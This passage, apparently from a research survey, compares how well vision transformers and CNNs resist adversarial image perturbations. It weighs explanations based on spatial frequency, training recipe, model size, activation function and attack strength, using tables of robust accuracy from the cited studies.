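The ViT therefore needs a budget about 2.4 times as large. This figure is rough because so few budgets were measured, and it comes from linear interpolation between them. If robust accuracy instead falls exponentially between measurements, the budgets are about 0.0012 for the ViT and 0.0004 for the ResNet, and the ratio is 3.1. The measurements by themselves show only that the ViT's half-success budget is above 0.001 and the ResNet's is below it. The ratio also depends on which ViT is used. With linear interpolation, it is 1.8 for ViT-B/16 and 1.4 for DeiT-S/16.

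Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, tested smaller steps, from a tenth of a grey level up to three grey levels, with PGD. Their success rates count images that the network misclassified without an attack. Removing those images gives the following rates:

| Budget in grey levels | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.7% | 31.0% |
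| 0.3 | 59.9% | 85.3% |
| 0.5 | 85.1% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 100% |

The half-success budget is about 0.26 grey levels for the ViT and 0.17 for the ResNet, a ratio of 1.5. Both values are close to those estimated from Shao and colleagues' figures (0.28 for ViT-B/16 and 0.15 for ResNet50-32x4d), even though the attack, test images and trained networks differed.

Removing the clean errors also changes one of Benz and colleagues' conclusions. They noted that some ViTs seemed less robust than CNNs at a perturbation budget of a tenth of a grey level. The reported attack success rate was 44.9% for a ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet and 35.8% for ResNet-50. But the ViT misclassified 20.8% of the images before any attack, and the ResNet 7%. Among images that each network initially classified correctly, the rates are 30.4% and 31.0%, so the ViT seemed less robust almost entirely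 because of its lower clean accuracy.

### Budgets below one grey level

In Shao and colleagues' comparison, attacks succeed half the time at a budget of 0.37 grey levels for ViT-S/16 and 0.15 for the ResNet. Rounding to 8 bits erases any change smaller than half a grey level, so if the attacker saved the images as ordinary files, the success rate at a budget of 0.001 would drop to zero for both networks and the 35-point gap between them would disappear.

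An attacker who works with ordinary image files needs a budget of at least one grey level, about 0.0039. Interpolating between Shao and colleagues' figures for 0.003 and 0.005 gives robust accuracy of about 3.5% for ViT-S/16 and 0.1% for the ResNet at that budget, or attack success rates of about 96% and nearly 100%. Benz and colleagues' measurements at one grey level agree. These rates may be slightly too high for image files, since an attacker limited to whole grey levels has fewer perturbations available. Still, replacing an ordinary CNN with an ordinary ViT would give very little protection against altered files.

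Rounding pixel values to whole numbers makes many published attacks less successful. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019), Bu, Duan and colleagues ran 20 open-source attack tools and checked whether the altered images still fooled the model after rounding. Success rates fell for fourteen tools, eight of them by more than 50 percentage points, and in some cases from 100% to 10%. Carlini and Wagner had raised the issue in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), observing that rounding rarely matters for FGSM at a budget of 0.1 but does matter for attacks that make much smaller changes. They rounded every image before counting a success and, if rounding had spoiled the attack, searched nearby whole-number images for one that worked.

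### Evidence from minimal perturbations and certificates

Some attacks search for the smallest change that fools the network instead of working within a fixed budget. Benz and colleagues ran two of these, measuring the change by its l2 norm. The Carlini and Wagner attack needed an average change of 0.468 for ViT-B/16 and 0.371 for ResNet-50, while DeepFool needed 0.425 and 0.287. The ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet needed smaller changes than ResNet-50 under both attacks (0.335 and 0.261), so here too only some ViTs were harder to fool than ResNet-50.

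Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, used the Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly. Its success rate was similar on every network except ViT-L/16, where it was lower. The attack needed larger changes on ViTs without convolutional parts than on ResNet-50, and the altered images scored worse on SSIM and on a measure of visible distortion. A version of the attack with a budget of 8/255 succeeded less often on ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 and again made larger changes.

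These results may partly reflect a short search. Aldahdooh and colleagues allowed the l2 attack 10 iterations at each stage, while Carlini and Wagner ran theirs for 10,000 and reported that it usually came close to the best solution within 1,000. A search that stops early finds perturbations larger than necessary, and the excess may be greater for one kind of network than for the other.

Benz and colleagues also tried an attack that uses only the network's final label, not its gradients. On 100 images, it needed an average l2 change of 3.98 for ViT-B/16, 7.41 for ViT-L/16 and 1.74 for ResNet-50. These changes are several times larger than those of the gradient attacks, so they are far from the smallest that would work. But the attack still needed larger changes for the ViTs than for ResNet-50, so the ViTs' advantage does not come only from gradients that are hard to follow.

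A certificate avoids the question of attack strength altogether, because it proves that no perturbation below a certain size can succeed. Shao and colleagues computed certificates with randomized smoothing. This method adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network label each copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, then no perturbation with an l2 norm below

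$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 0.32. Because the method estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

The radius is in the l2 norm, so it has to be converted to a per-value budget. If all 150,528 values of an image change by ε, the l2 norm of the change is ε√150,528, or about 388ε. A radius of 0.4 therefore covers every perturbation within a budget of about 0.001. At that radius, certified accuracy was 44.2% for ViT-S/16 and 31.4% for ResNet-50.

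This 13-point gap supports the ranking but is weaker evidence of resistance to attack than it seems. Ordinary networks do badly on noisy images, so Shao and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each network to clean the noisy copies before classification. Even with the denoiser and no attack, ViT-S/16 classified 64.8% of noisy images correctly and the ResNets only 47.8%. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.4 is 68% of that starting accuracy for the ViT and 66% for ResNet-50. Most of the certified gap therefore comes from how well each network and its denoiser handle random noise. Shao and colleagues also found it harder to train a denoiser for the ResNet.

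### Fine detail as the explanation

Shao and colleagues explain the gap in terms of spatial frequency. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the image and carry broad shapes and shading, while high-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next and carry sharp edges and fine texture. Shao and colleagues argue that CNNs learn many high-frequency patterns that happen to correlate with certain labels but have little meaning, and that ViTs learn fewer of them.

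An edge filter shows why such features might be fragile. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour responds to vertical edges. Brightening the whole image by ε leaves its output unchanged, but raising and lowering alternate columns by ε changes its output by 2ε at every position. For a feature that averages a 16 by 16 patch, the alternating columns cancel out, and the even brightening shifts the average by ε. With the same budget, an attacker can therefore have more effect on a network that relies on features like the edge filter.

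The ViT design allows the model to learn fragile features. Its first layer computes weighted sums of the 768 values in each patch, and the weights can be set to detect fine stripes as easily as to compute averages. The explanation is therefore about what ViTs tend to learn, which may depend on their training as well as their architecture.

To test the idea, Shao and colleagues ran PGD on each network, split the perturbation into spatial frequencies, and kept only the low or the high band. The low band contained the lowest 32 by 32 frequencies out of 224 by 224, and the high band contained the highest 192 by 192. They then added the band they had kept to the image and measured robust accuracy.

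| Network | High band, 0.001 | High band, 0.01 | Low band, 0.001 | Low band, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 70.8% | 40.4% | 74.0% | 59.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.3% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 55.8% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 47.7% | 3.3% | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 53.1% | 6.8% | 80.3% | 76.4% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 56.6% | 6.7% | 69.4% | 60.0% |

As the budget grew from 0.001 to 0.01, the high-frequency part of the attack cut robust accuracy by 44 points for the ResNet and 33 points for ViT-B/16, while the low-frequency part cut it by 16 points for both. At 0.01, the complete perturbation reduced both networks' robust accuracy to below 1%. The high-frequency part alone caused nearly all of that drop for the ResNet, but ViT-B/16 still classified a third of all test images correctly under it, so the attack on the ViT must depend more on the rest of the perturbation.

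Comparing the two bands is risky because they differ so much in size. The low band contains 2% of the patterns and the high band 73%, with the remaining quarter in neither. If a perturbation were spread evenly over all patterns, the low-band filter would reduce its typical pixel change to one-seventh of the original, while the high-band filter would reduce it only to six-sevenths. The low-frequency attacks may have done little damage simply because the filter left little of the perturbation.

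Comparing two networks within the same frequency band is fairer but still imperfect, because Shao and colleagues filtered each perturbation after the search had finished and so did not look for the strongest high-frequency attack on either network. An attack on the ViT that searched only high frequencies might do better than one that searched all frequencies and was then filtered.

Networks other than CNNs can also be sensitive to fine detail. MLP-Mixer cuts images into patches like a ViT but mixes them with fully connected layers, without convolutions or self-attention. Its results in the high band look more like the ResNet's than the ViT's. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) report a similar pattern in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, which studies a newer kind of network that scans the patches in sequence. These models stayed over 90% robust even to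 strong low-frequency attacks but degraded quickly under high-frequency ones.

Shao and colleagues also compared pictures of what the first layers detect. Edges and lines are obvious in the pictures for the CNNs but hard to see in those for ViT-B/16. But to get maps of equal size, they enlarged the ViT's input eightfold in each direction, so each 16-by-16-pixel patch covered only 2 by 2 pixels of the usual image. Enlarging an image smooths it, which would make edges within a patch fainter regardless of what the network had learned.

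### Other tests of the frequency explanation

JPEG compression discards much of an image's fine detail, so it offers an independent check. Aldahdooh and colleagues attacked their networks with PGD at 4/255, compressed the altered images, and measured how many the networks still misclassified.

| Network | Error before JPEG | Error after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 99.9% | 91.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.5% | 90.2% |
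| ResNet-50 | 98.7% | 27.9% |
| VGG16 | 99.6% | 73.8% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 99.9% | 25.0% |

Compression undid most attacks on ResNet-50 and few of those on the plain ViTs, as the frequency explanation predicts. VGG16 fits less well, since it is a CNN and most attacks on it survived. Compression also reverses the practical ranking, making ViT-B/16 much easier to attack than ResNet-50. The gap narrows if the attacker allows for such processing in advance. One attack that did so produced errors after JPEG compression of 85.4% for ResNet-50 and 94.8% for ViT-B/16.

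Benz and colleagues tested the networks on filtered images, without any attack. Removing fine detail lowered the accuracy of CNNs more sharply than that of ViTs, and removing coarse structure hurt ViTs the most. This suggests that the two kinds of network rely on different information, but the link between that difference and robustness is only a correlation across a small set of networks.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, applied a similar filter to adversarial images from three small-image datasets, mostly at a budget of 8/255. They started with only the lowest frequencies and gradually restored the higher ones. On CIFAR-10, CNN accuracy first rose to about 40% as the images became clearer, then fell to zero as the higher frequencies brought back the rest of the attack. For transformers, the coarse part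 of the perturbation was enough to reduce accuracy to 10 to 20 points below that on unaltered images filtered in the same way. An attack that works through coarse patterns does not seem to have to be difficult, since the transformers tested included Swin-B, which had a robust accuracy of only 2.4% in Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack test at a budget of 0.001.

Two studies contradict the idea that attacks on CNNs are mainly high-frequency. Aldahdooh and colleagues plotted the frequencies of individual perturbations and found that those for ResNet-50 were concentrated at low frequencies, while those for ViTs spread across the whole range. They attributed the ViTs' robustness to this wide spread. This is hard to reconcile with their own JPEG results, in which removing fine detail protected the ResNet.

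Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the frequencies attacks act through depend on the training images. Attacks on a CNN with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 acted mainly through high frequencies, while attacks on CNNs trained on ImageNet, the collection Shao and colleagues used, acted through low and middle ones.

The studies conflict partly because they define low frequency differently. Maiya and colleagues divide the spectrum into 64 frequencies and count roughly the lower half as low. Shao and colleagues' low band stops at a seventh of the maximum frequency in each direction and contains 2% of the patterns, so their high band includes much of what Maiya and colleagues call low or middle frequency. Both could be right that attacks on ImageNet CNNs avoid the very lowest frequencies, but then "fine detail" is a misleading name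 for what the CNNs depend on.

### Changing the architecture or the features

The tests above compare trained networks or alter their input images. To show that a feature causes the robustness gap, researchers would have to change that feature in the network, keep everything else the same, and see whether robustness changes.

Shao and colleagues' hybrid models come closer to this. ViT-B/16-Res uses the ViT-B/16 transformer but takes its patches from a ResNet's output. It had higher clean accuracy than ViT-B/16, 84.0% against 75.7%, but lower accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.001, 27.7% against 39.8%. The convolutional front end thus raised the attack success rate from 47% to 67%. The high-frequency part of the PGD perturbation at 0.01 reduced the hybrid's accuracy to 7.3%, close to that of the CNNs, while the low-frequency part barely affected it.

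T2T-ViT repeatedly merges neighbouring patches before the transformer, which helps it pick up local structure. T2T-ViT-14 had a robust accuracy of 12.9%, and T2T-ViT-24, which has ten more transformer layers, had 20.8%. Shao and colleagues compare T2T-ViT-14 with ViT-S/16, which had 48.1%, but ViT-S/16 has more than twice as many parameters and was trained on far more images. DeiT-S/16 is a better match because it has the same 22 million parameters as T2T-ViT-14 and used no extra training images. Its robust accuracy was 17 points higher than T2T-ViT-14's, compared with 35 points higher for ViT-S/16.

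In the hybrids, added local processing tends to go with lower robustness and greater sensitivity to high frequencies. But Shao and colleagues compared separately trained networks that also differed in other ways, rather than retraining one network with and without a convolutional front end under otherwise identical conditions.

Benz and colleagues trained three different architectures on the same data, but used only two pictures, one with a vertical black stripe in the centre and one with a horizontal stripe. Each network had just under 5 million parameters. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an l2 change of 12.6 for the CNN, 25.1 for a fully connected network and 27.8 for the ViT. The perturbation for the CNN had stripes all over the image, while the one for the fully connected network had a single stripe in the middle.

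This suggests an explanation other than frequency. A CNN applies the same filters at every position, so evidence for the wrong label counts wherever an attacker places it. This weight sharing is part of the architecture, so the effect would not depend on whether the CNN learned coarse or fine features. But Benz and colleagues call the link vague, and two pictures can hardly establish how networks behave on ImageNet.

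The most direct test of the frequency explanation involves only CNNs. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied CNNs trained to make their internal representations more like recordings of human brain activity. These networks resist attacks better than ordinary CNNs. The team measured the attacks' power at different frequencies, in cycles per image (the number of times a wave repeats across the picture). More power in the highest band, 56 to 112 cycles, was associated with lower robustness (a rank correlation of −0.81), while more power between 28 and 56 cycles was associated with higher robustness (0.98).

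They then tried to produce the robustness by directly changing which frequencies the networks relied on. They trained new CNNs on image sets in which 30% or 50% of the images had one frequency band intact and the rest scrambled. Steering the networks towards the band from 28 to 56 cycles shifted attacks to that band but made the networks less robust. Steering them towards low frequencies brought at best modest gains in robustness, even though it shifted their frequency use much further than the brain recordings had.

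Shao, Ren and colleagues conclude that the change in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations and not the main source of robustness. Their results also reveal a problem with the earlier filter experiment. Its high band starts at about 16 cycles per image, so it combines the band associated with higher robustness and the band associated with lower robustness, and treats both as fine detail.

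The experiment leaves the question open for ViTs, which may gain more from coarse features than CNNs do. But it shows that even a near-perfect correlation between frequency and robustness can suggest the wrong cause. A comparable test for transformers would steer a ViT towards fine detail during training, with its architecture and training images otherwise unchanged, and measure whether its half-success budget falls towards that of a CNN.

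## The view that training and model size explain the difference

In 2021, Bai and colleagues argued that transformers had gained their reputation for robustness from unfair comparisons. Studies had compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with ViT-B, which has about 86 million. The networks also differed in their training images, the number of passes over those images (epochs), and augmentation, the random alteration of training pictures. Any of these differences might make a network harder to attack. The same objection applies to the 35-point gap that Shao and colleagues found at a budget of 0.001, because their ViT-S/16 has 49 million parameters and their ResNet has 25 million, and only the ViT had trained on extra images.

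### The matched pair

Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S on ImageNet alone, for 100 epochs each. The two models are close in size, and their clean accuracies were almost equal, at 76.9% and 76.8%.

The training recipes still differed. An optimizer turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. The ResNet used the traditional one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while DeiT-S used AdamW, which adapts the size of the change for each weight. The learning rate, which scales all these changes, fell in three abrupt steps for the ResNet and smoothly for DeiT-S. DeiT-S also used three strong augmentations that the ResNet did not: RandAugment, which distorts pictures at random; MixUp, which blends two pictures; and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another. Without these augmentations, DeiT-S overfits and loses a good deal of accuracy.

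Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, the ResNet had a robust accuracy of 17.8% and DeiT-S had 22.1%. At 4/255, both had 0%. The 4.3-point gap at the smaller budget is too large to be sampling error, because the test used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. But it comes from one trained network of each kind, and a second pair might give a somewhat different gap.

Linear interpolation puts the half-success budget at about 0.00065 for the ResNet and 0.00070 for DeiT-S, a ratio of 1.1. The same method gave a ratio of 2.4 for Shao and colleagues' ViT-S/16 and ResNet. If robust accuracy falls exponentially with the budget, rather than linearly, the ratios are 1.2 and 3.1.

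Part of this reduction comes simply from choosing a different transformer. Shao and colleagues also tested a public DeiT-S, which is as small as the one in the matched pair and used no extra images. Comparing the two DeiT-S results shows what happened to the rest of the gap:

| Robust accuracy at 0.001 | ResNet | DeiT-S | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public networks | 13.2% | 30.2% | 17.0 points |
| Matched pair | 17.8% | 22.1% | 4.3 points |

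The gap shrank by 12.7 points, and about 8 of those points came from DeiT-S becoming less robust. This split is approximate because Shao and colleagues used only 1,000 images and a variant of ResNet-50, but matching seems to have weakened the transformer more than it strengthened the CNN. DeiT's standard recipe runs for 300 epochs and includes three more techniques to reduce overfitting, which Bai and colleagues removed to suit the shorter schedule.

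Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, argue against cutting DeiT's training down to match a CNN's. Doing so makes DeiT underperform, they say, which is of little use to someone who wants the most robust network available. Shao and colleagues make a similar case for using networks that their designers had tuned separately. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Using the same training recipe helps to isolate the effect of architecture, but only if the recipe suits both networks equally well. Tuning them separately allows a comparison of the networks people would use in practice.

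### Model size and extra data

Model size alone explains little of the robustness gap between CNNs and ViTs with ordinary training. Shao and colleagues' three ViTs have 49, 87 and 304 million parameters, and the smallest was the most robust at a perturbation budget of 0.001. VGG16, a CNN with 138 million parameters, was far less robust than DeiT-S, a ViT with 22 million.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern using a measure of how much networks rely on robust features. Parameter counts did not correlate with this measure, and three transformers clustered above the CNNs. The paper adds that the best CNNs, such as EfficientNet, can be comparably robust on benchmarks.

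Parameter count is also a poor measure of size. Pinto and colleagues point out that ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 have almost the same number of parameters (307 and 305 million), but ViT-L/16 needs four times as much computation because it cuts the image into more, smaller patches.

Shao and colleagues found evidence against extra training data as the explanation. The two CNNs they tested with extra training images were less robust than a similar CNN trained without them. The comparison is inexact because those CNNs learned from the extra images by a different method from the ViTs, but the result makes it hard to believe that more images would have made the CNNs as robust as the ViTs. It does not rule out augmentation or training length as explanations.

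A larger survey also found that the amount of training data had a weak effect, though against a different kind of attack. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attack success rate was 3.2 points lower with ten times as much data and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many parameters. Their attacks used visible changes such as geometric masks, blur and changes of artistic style, with no perturbation budget and no access to gradients, so the larger effect of model size may not hold for small pixel changes.

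### Augmentation and patch attacks

The clearest case of training closing a gap comes from an attack that pastes textured patches onto an image. The patches cover at most a tenth of the image but can change the pixels there by any amount. When Bai and colleagues ran the attack on their matched pair, the ResNet kept 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 47.7%.

They then retrained the ResNet with DeiT-S's augmentations. CutMix alone raised its accuracy under attack to 49.1%, and CutMix with RandAugment raised it to 52.4%. The ResNet's architecture had not changed, so the transformer's 28-point advantage came from augmentation rather than architecture. CutMix probably helps because it trains a network on pictures with a piece covered up, which is similar to what the patch attack does.

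That is no reason to expect CutMix to help against tiny changes to every pixel. Bai and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S's optimizer, learning-rate schedule and augmentations together, but they report its results only on unusual images, not under attack. Running AutoAttack on that network at 0.001 would have shown how much of the remaining 4-point gap was due to the recipe.

ConvNeXt-S is an imperfect substitute, a CNN trained on ImageNet alone with a recipe close to DeiT's. In Shao and colleagues' test, it had a robust accuracy of 15.9% at a perturbation budget of 0.001, about half that of DeiT-S, so a modern recipe does not make every CNN as robust as DeiT-S. But a Swin Transformer, which also has a similar recipe, had only 7.9%. Architecture seems to matter here, though CNNs are not always less robust than transformers.

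### The adversarially trained pair

Since neither network withstands 4/255 after ordinary training, Bai and colleagues also compared the two after adversarial training. At each step, this method attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Formally, it looks for parameters θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

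The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. The attack used a single PGD step at 4/255 to save computation.

Most of the training recipe did not transfer between DeiT-S and the ResNet in either direction. DeiT-S failed to learn when trained with its full augmentations from the start, and kept only about 4% accuracy under a short PGD attack. Strengthening the augmentations gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. Giving DeiT-S the CNN's optimizer and light augmentation made training stable but cut its clean accuracy by 6.6 points and its accuracy under 100-step PGD by 8.4 points. The ResNet's training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with the strong augmentations.

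What did transfer was the activation function. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, while DeiT-S uses a smoother function called GELU. The table compares the networks under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 26.41% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 35.51% | 47.3% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 35.50% | 46.6% |

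Replacing ReLU with GELU raised the ResNet's robust accuracy by 9 points, to the same level as DeiT-S's. The two networks' attack success rates differ by less than a point because their clean accuracies differ slightly. This is strong evidence that a CNN can match DeiT-S at this perturbation budget without self-attention.

### Why a smooth activation helps

ReLU returns zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. Its derivative therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as the input crosses zero. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, compared it with a smooth approximation called parametric softplus:

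$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1 + e^{\alpha x}) \qquad \text{with derivative} \qquad f'(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha x}}$$

Suppose a small change to the image moves an activation function's input from −0.01 to 0.01. ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1, while the derivative of softplus with α = 10 rises only from about 0.475 to 0.525. With ReLU, a gradient computed at one point can therefore be a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. This affects both steps of adversarial training, which uses gradients to construct the attack and to update the weights.

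Xie and colleagues separated the two effects in a ResNet-50. They kept ReLU for computing the network's output but used softplus's derivative when computing gradients during training. Under 200-step PGD at 4/255, robust accuracy was:

| Where training used the smooth derivative | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (ordinary ReLU) | 33.0% |
| Constructing the attack | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 35.8% |
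| Both | 36.9% |
| Both, with softplus also replacing ReLU in the network | 38.7% |

Other smooth functions did even better, and the best, SiLU, reached 42.3% robust accuracy. More computation was a poor substitute for a smooth function. Adding a second attack step during training raised the ReLU network's robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, and doubling the number of epochs lowered it by 1.8 points.

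### Whether the activation belongs to the recipe

Bai and colleagues describe their result as a CNN adopting the transformer's training recipe. But the activation function usually counts as part of the architecture, since it changes what the network computes after training. Xie and colleagues call the change of activation function "architectural smoothness".

Their experiment shows that the distinction is unclear in practice. Softplus raised robust accuracy by 5.7 points, but 3.9 of those points, about two-thirds, came from better gradients during training, with ReLU still in the finished network. They did not separate the gain this way for GELU, so the share due to training may differ for the ResNet in the matched pair.

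GELU is not specific to transformers, since ConvNeXt also uses it. The adversarially trained pair is therefore stronger evidence against self-attention as the cause of the gap than it is for training as the cause. It also provides little evidence about networks with ordinary training, where ConvNeXt-S had low robust accuracy despite using GELU.

### Evidence from natural shifts

Much of the wider dispute about CNNs and transformers concerns natural shifts, where test images differ from the training images for reasons other than an attack. Such images include blurred photographs, sketches, paintings and objects in unusual settings. Resistance to natural shifts is a different property from resistance to small worst-case perturbations, and the evidence on the two supports different conclusions.

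DeiT-S did better than its matched ResNet on all three natural-shift tests. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, it scored 12.2% against the ResNet's 3.2%. Training the ResNet with the complete DeiT-S recipe raised its score only to 4.5%. Bai and colleagues concluded that the gap under attack came from training, but the gap on natural shifts came from the transformer's self-attention-like architecture.

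Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, challenged the second half of that conclusion. They trained a range of CNNs with the standard 300-epoch DeiT recipe and changed the architecture in three ways. They cut the input into 16 by 16 patches, enlarged the filters to as much as 11 by 11, and removed some activation and normalization layers (which rescale values between layers). One of the resulting CNNs compares with DeiT-S as follows:

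| Natural-shift test | CNN before changes | CNN after changes | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered textures (Stylized-ImageNet) | 10.6% | 18.6% | 16.2% |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 41.3% | 45.9% | 41.9% |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 29.1% | 33.0% | 29.1% |

The improved CNN also had a slightly lower error than DeiT-S on corrupted images, but it scored only 12.3% on ImageNet-A, against 19.9% for DeiT-S. Because every network used the same training recipe, the gains came from architecture, and none of the changes involved attention. Wang and colleagues did not test perturbation attacks, so their CNNs might still fail at the same small budgets as an ordinary ResNet.

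Pinto and colleagues compared ConvNeXt with ViT and Swin, keeping each network's own training recipe and training nearly all of them on the same 14 million extra images. They found no overall winner in tests of natural shifts, the reliability of the networks' confidence and the detection of unfamiliar objects. They also warned that ImageNet-A is biased against ResNets, because its creators selected pictures that ResNets got wrong.

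One experiment by Pinto and colleagues bears on the claim that transformers learn better features. They joined handwritten digits to colour photographs so that each half indicated the correct label. Swapping the digits at random reduced accuracy to about chance for both CNNs and transformers, while swapping the photographs made almost no difference to most networks. Both kinds of network had learned the simpler cue, the digit, and ignored the photograph. They did not attack the networks in this experiment either, so it weakens the general claim but does not measure robustness to perturbations.

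### Later controlled comparisons

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, provide the most detailed test of how the recipe affects the ranking. They adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T, with 29 million parameters, and ViT-S, with 22 million, and improved the recipe in steps. They also tried each network with a convolutional stem, a few small convolutional layers that replace the initial cutting into patches. Robust accuracy at 4/255 was:

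| Recipe (each row adds to the one above) | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T with stem | ViT-S with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 31.8% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Start from a network with ordinary training | 41.6% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 39.2% | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 44.0% | 49.5% | 48.1% |

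The full recipe added about 12 points to each plain network, more than any gap between the two in the table. The ranking also depended on how much of the recipe was applied. With the convolutional stem, ViT-S led ConvNeXt by 2.1 points after the second step and trailed it by 3.5 after the third. Heavy augmentation had helped ConvNeXt immediately, while ViT-S needed longer training to benefit. Using the same recipe for both networks can therefore favor one of them, which supports Shao and colleagues' reason for avoiding a common recipe.

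Singh and colleagues also retested the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S from the matched comparison. At 4/255 they were again close, at 35.5% and 36.6%. But under an l2 budget of 2, a kind of attack neither was trained against, the ResNet scored 18.2% and the transformer 41.4%. Their parity under l-infinity attacks may therefore not extend to other kinds. After the full recipe, ConvNeXt-T scored 38.0% on the same l2 test and ViT-S scored 37.5%, so not all CNNs share the ResNet's l2 weakness.

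*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapts 40 pre-trained networks in three size classes to six small datasets, using adversarial training at 4/255. It tunes the training settings separately for each combination of network and dataset instead of using a common recipe. CNNs came first on all six datasets, and the best network overall was a ConvNeXt with 80 to 90 million parameters.

The ranking combines accuracy on clean and corrupted images with accuracy under three kinds of AutoAttack, so it doesn't reflect l-infinity robustness alone. The effect of training again depended on architecture. TRADES, a version of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's predictions on clean and altered images, helped CNNs and hybrids but made little difference on average for attention-based networks.

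Transformers can do much worse when training data is scarce. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026), ViT-B/16 performed poorly on CIFAR-10 under every adversarial training method tested. The paper's explanation is that a ViT underfits when it starts from random weights on such a small dataset, and that its noisy gradients misdirect the attack used in training. Noisy gradients can be overcome, though. On ImageNet, starting from networks with ordinary training, Singh and colleagues brought a ViT-B with a convolutional stem to 54.7% at 4/255, within 1.5 points of a ConvNeXt-B trained the same way.

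## The view that the difference depends on the attack

Misleading gradients can spoil a test as well as training. A test finds only the smallest budget at which the attack's search succeeded, and the true minimum may be lower. If the search overshoots that minimum by a factor k, which can differ between networks, then

$$\frac{\text{measured ViT budget}}{\text{measured CNN budget}} = \frac{k_{\text{ViT}}}{k_{\text{CNN}}} \times \frac{\text{true ViT budget}}{\text{true CNN budget}}$$

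If two networks were equally fragile but the attack overshot 2.4 times as far on the ViT, the result would match the difference that Shao and colleagues measured between ViT-S/16 and their ResNet. This worry is reasonable because researchers developed the standard attacks on CNNs, before ViTs were in wide use.

Critics also argue that capping the change to every pixel equally is only one way to limit an attacker, and that transformers may be more fragile than convolutional networks under other limits. If so, the measured budgets would still be correct, but the general claim that transformers are robust would be weaker. The dispute is still open, and *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes the literature as conflicting.

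### From PGD to AutoAttack

Shao and colleagues ran both 40-step PGD and AutoAttack on the same networks, so their results show how much a measured budget depends on the attack. The table gives robust accuracy at two budgets. Its last two columns give the half-success budget in grey levels, estimated by linear interpolation.

| Network | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | PGD, 0.003 | AutoAttack, 0.003 | Half-success, PGD | Half-success, AutoAttack |
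|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 55.4% | 48.1% | 24.6% | 6.0% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 48.9% | 30.2% | 17.6% | 1.2% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Swin-S | 40.0% | 7.9% | 12.4% | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 42.4% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 28.2% | 13.2% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.15 |

At a budget of 0.003, ViT-S/16 was about three-quarters less robust under AutoAttack than under PGD. At 0.001, Swin-S ranked above the ResNet under PGD but below it under AutoAttack.

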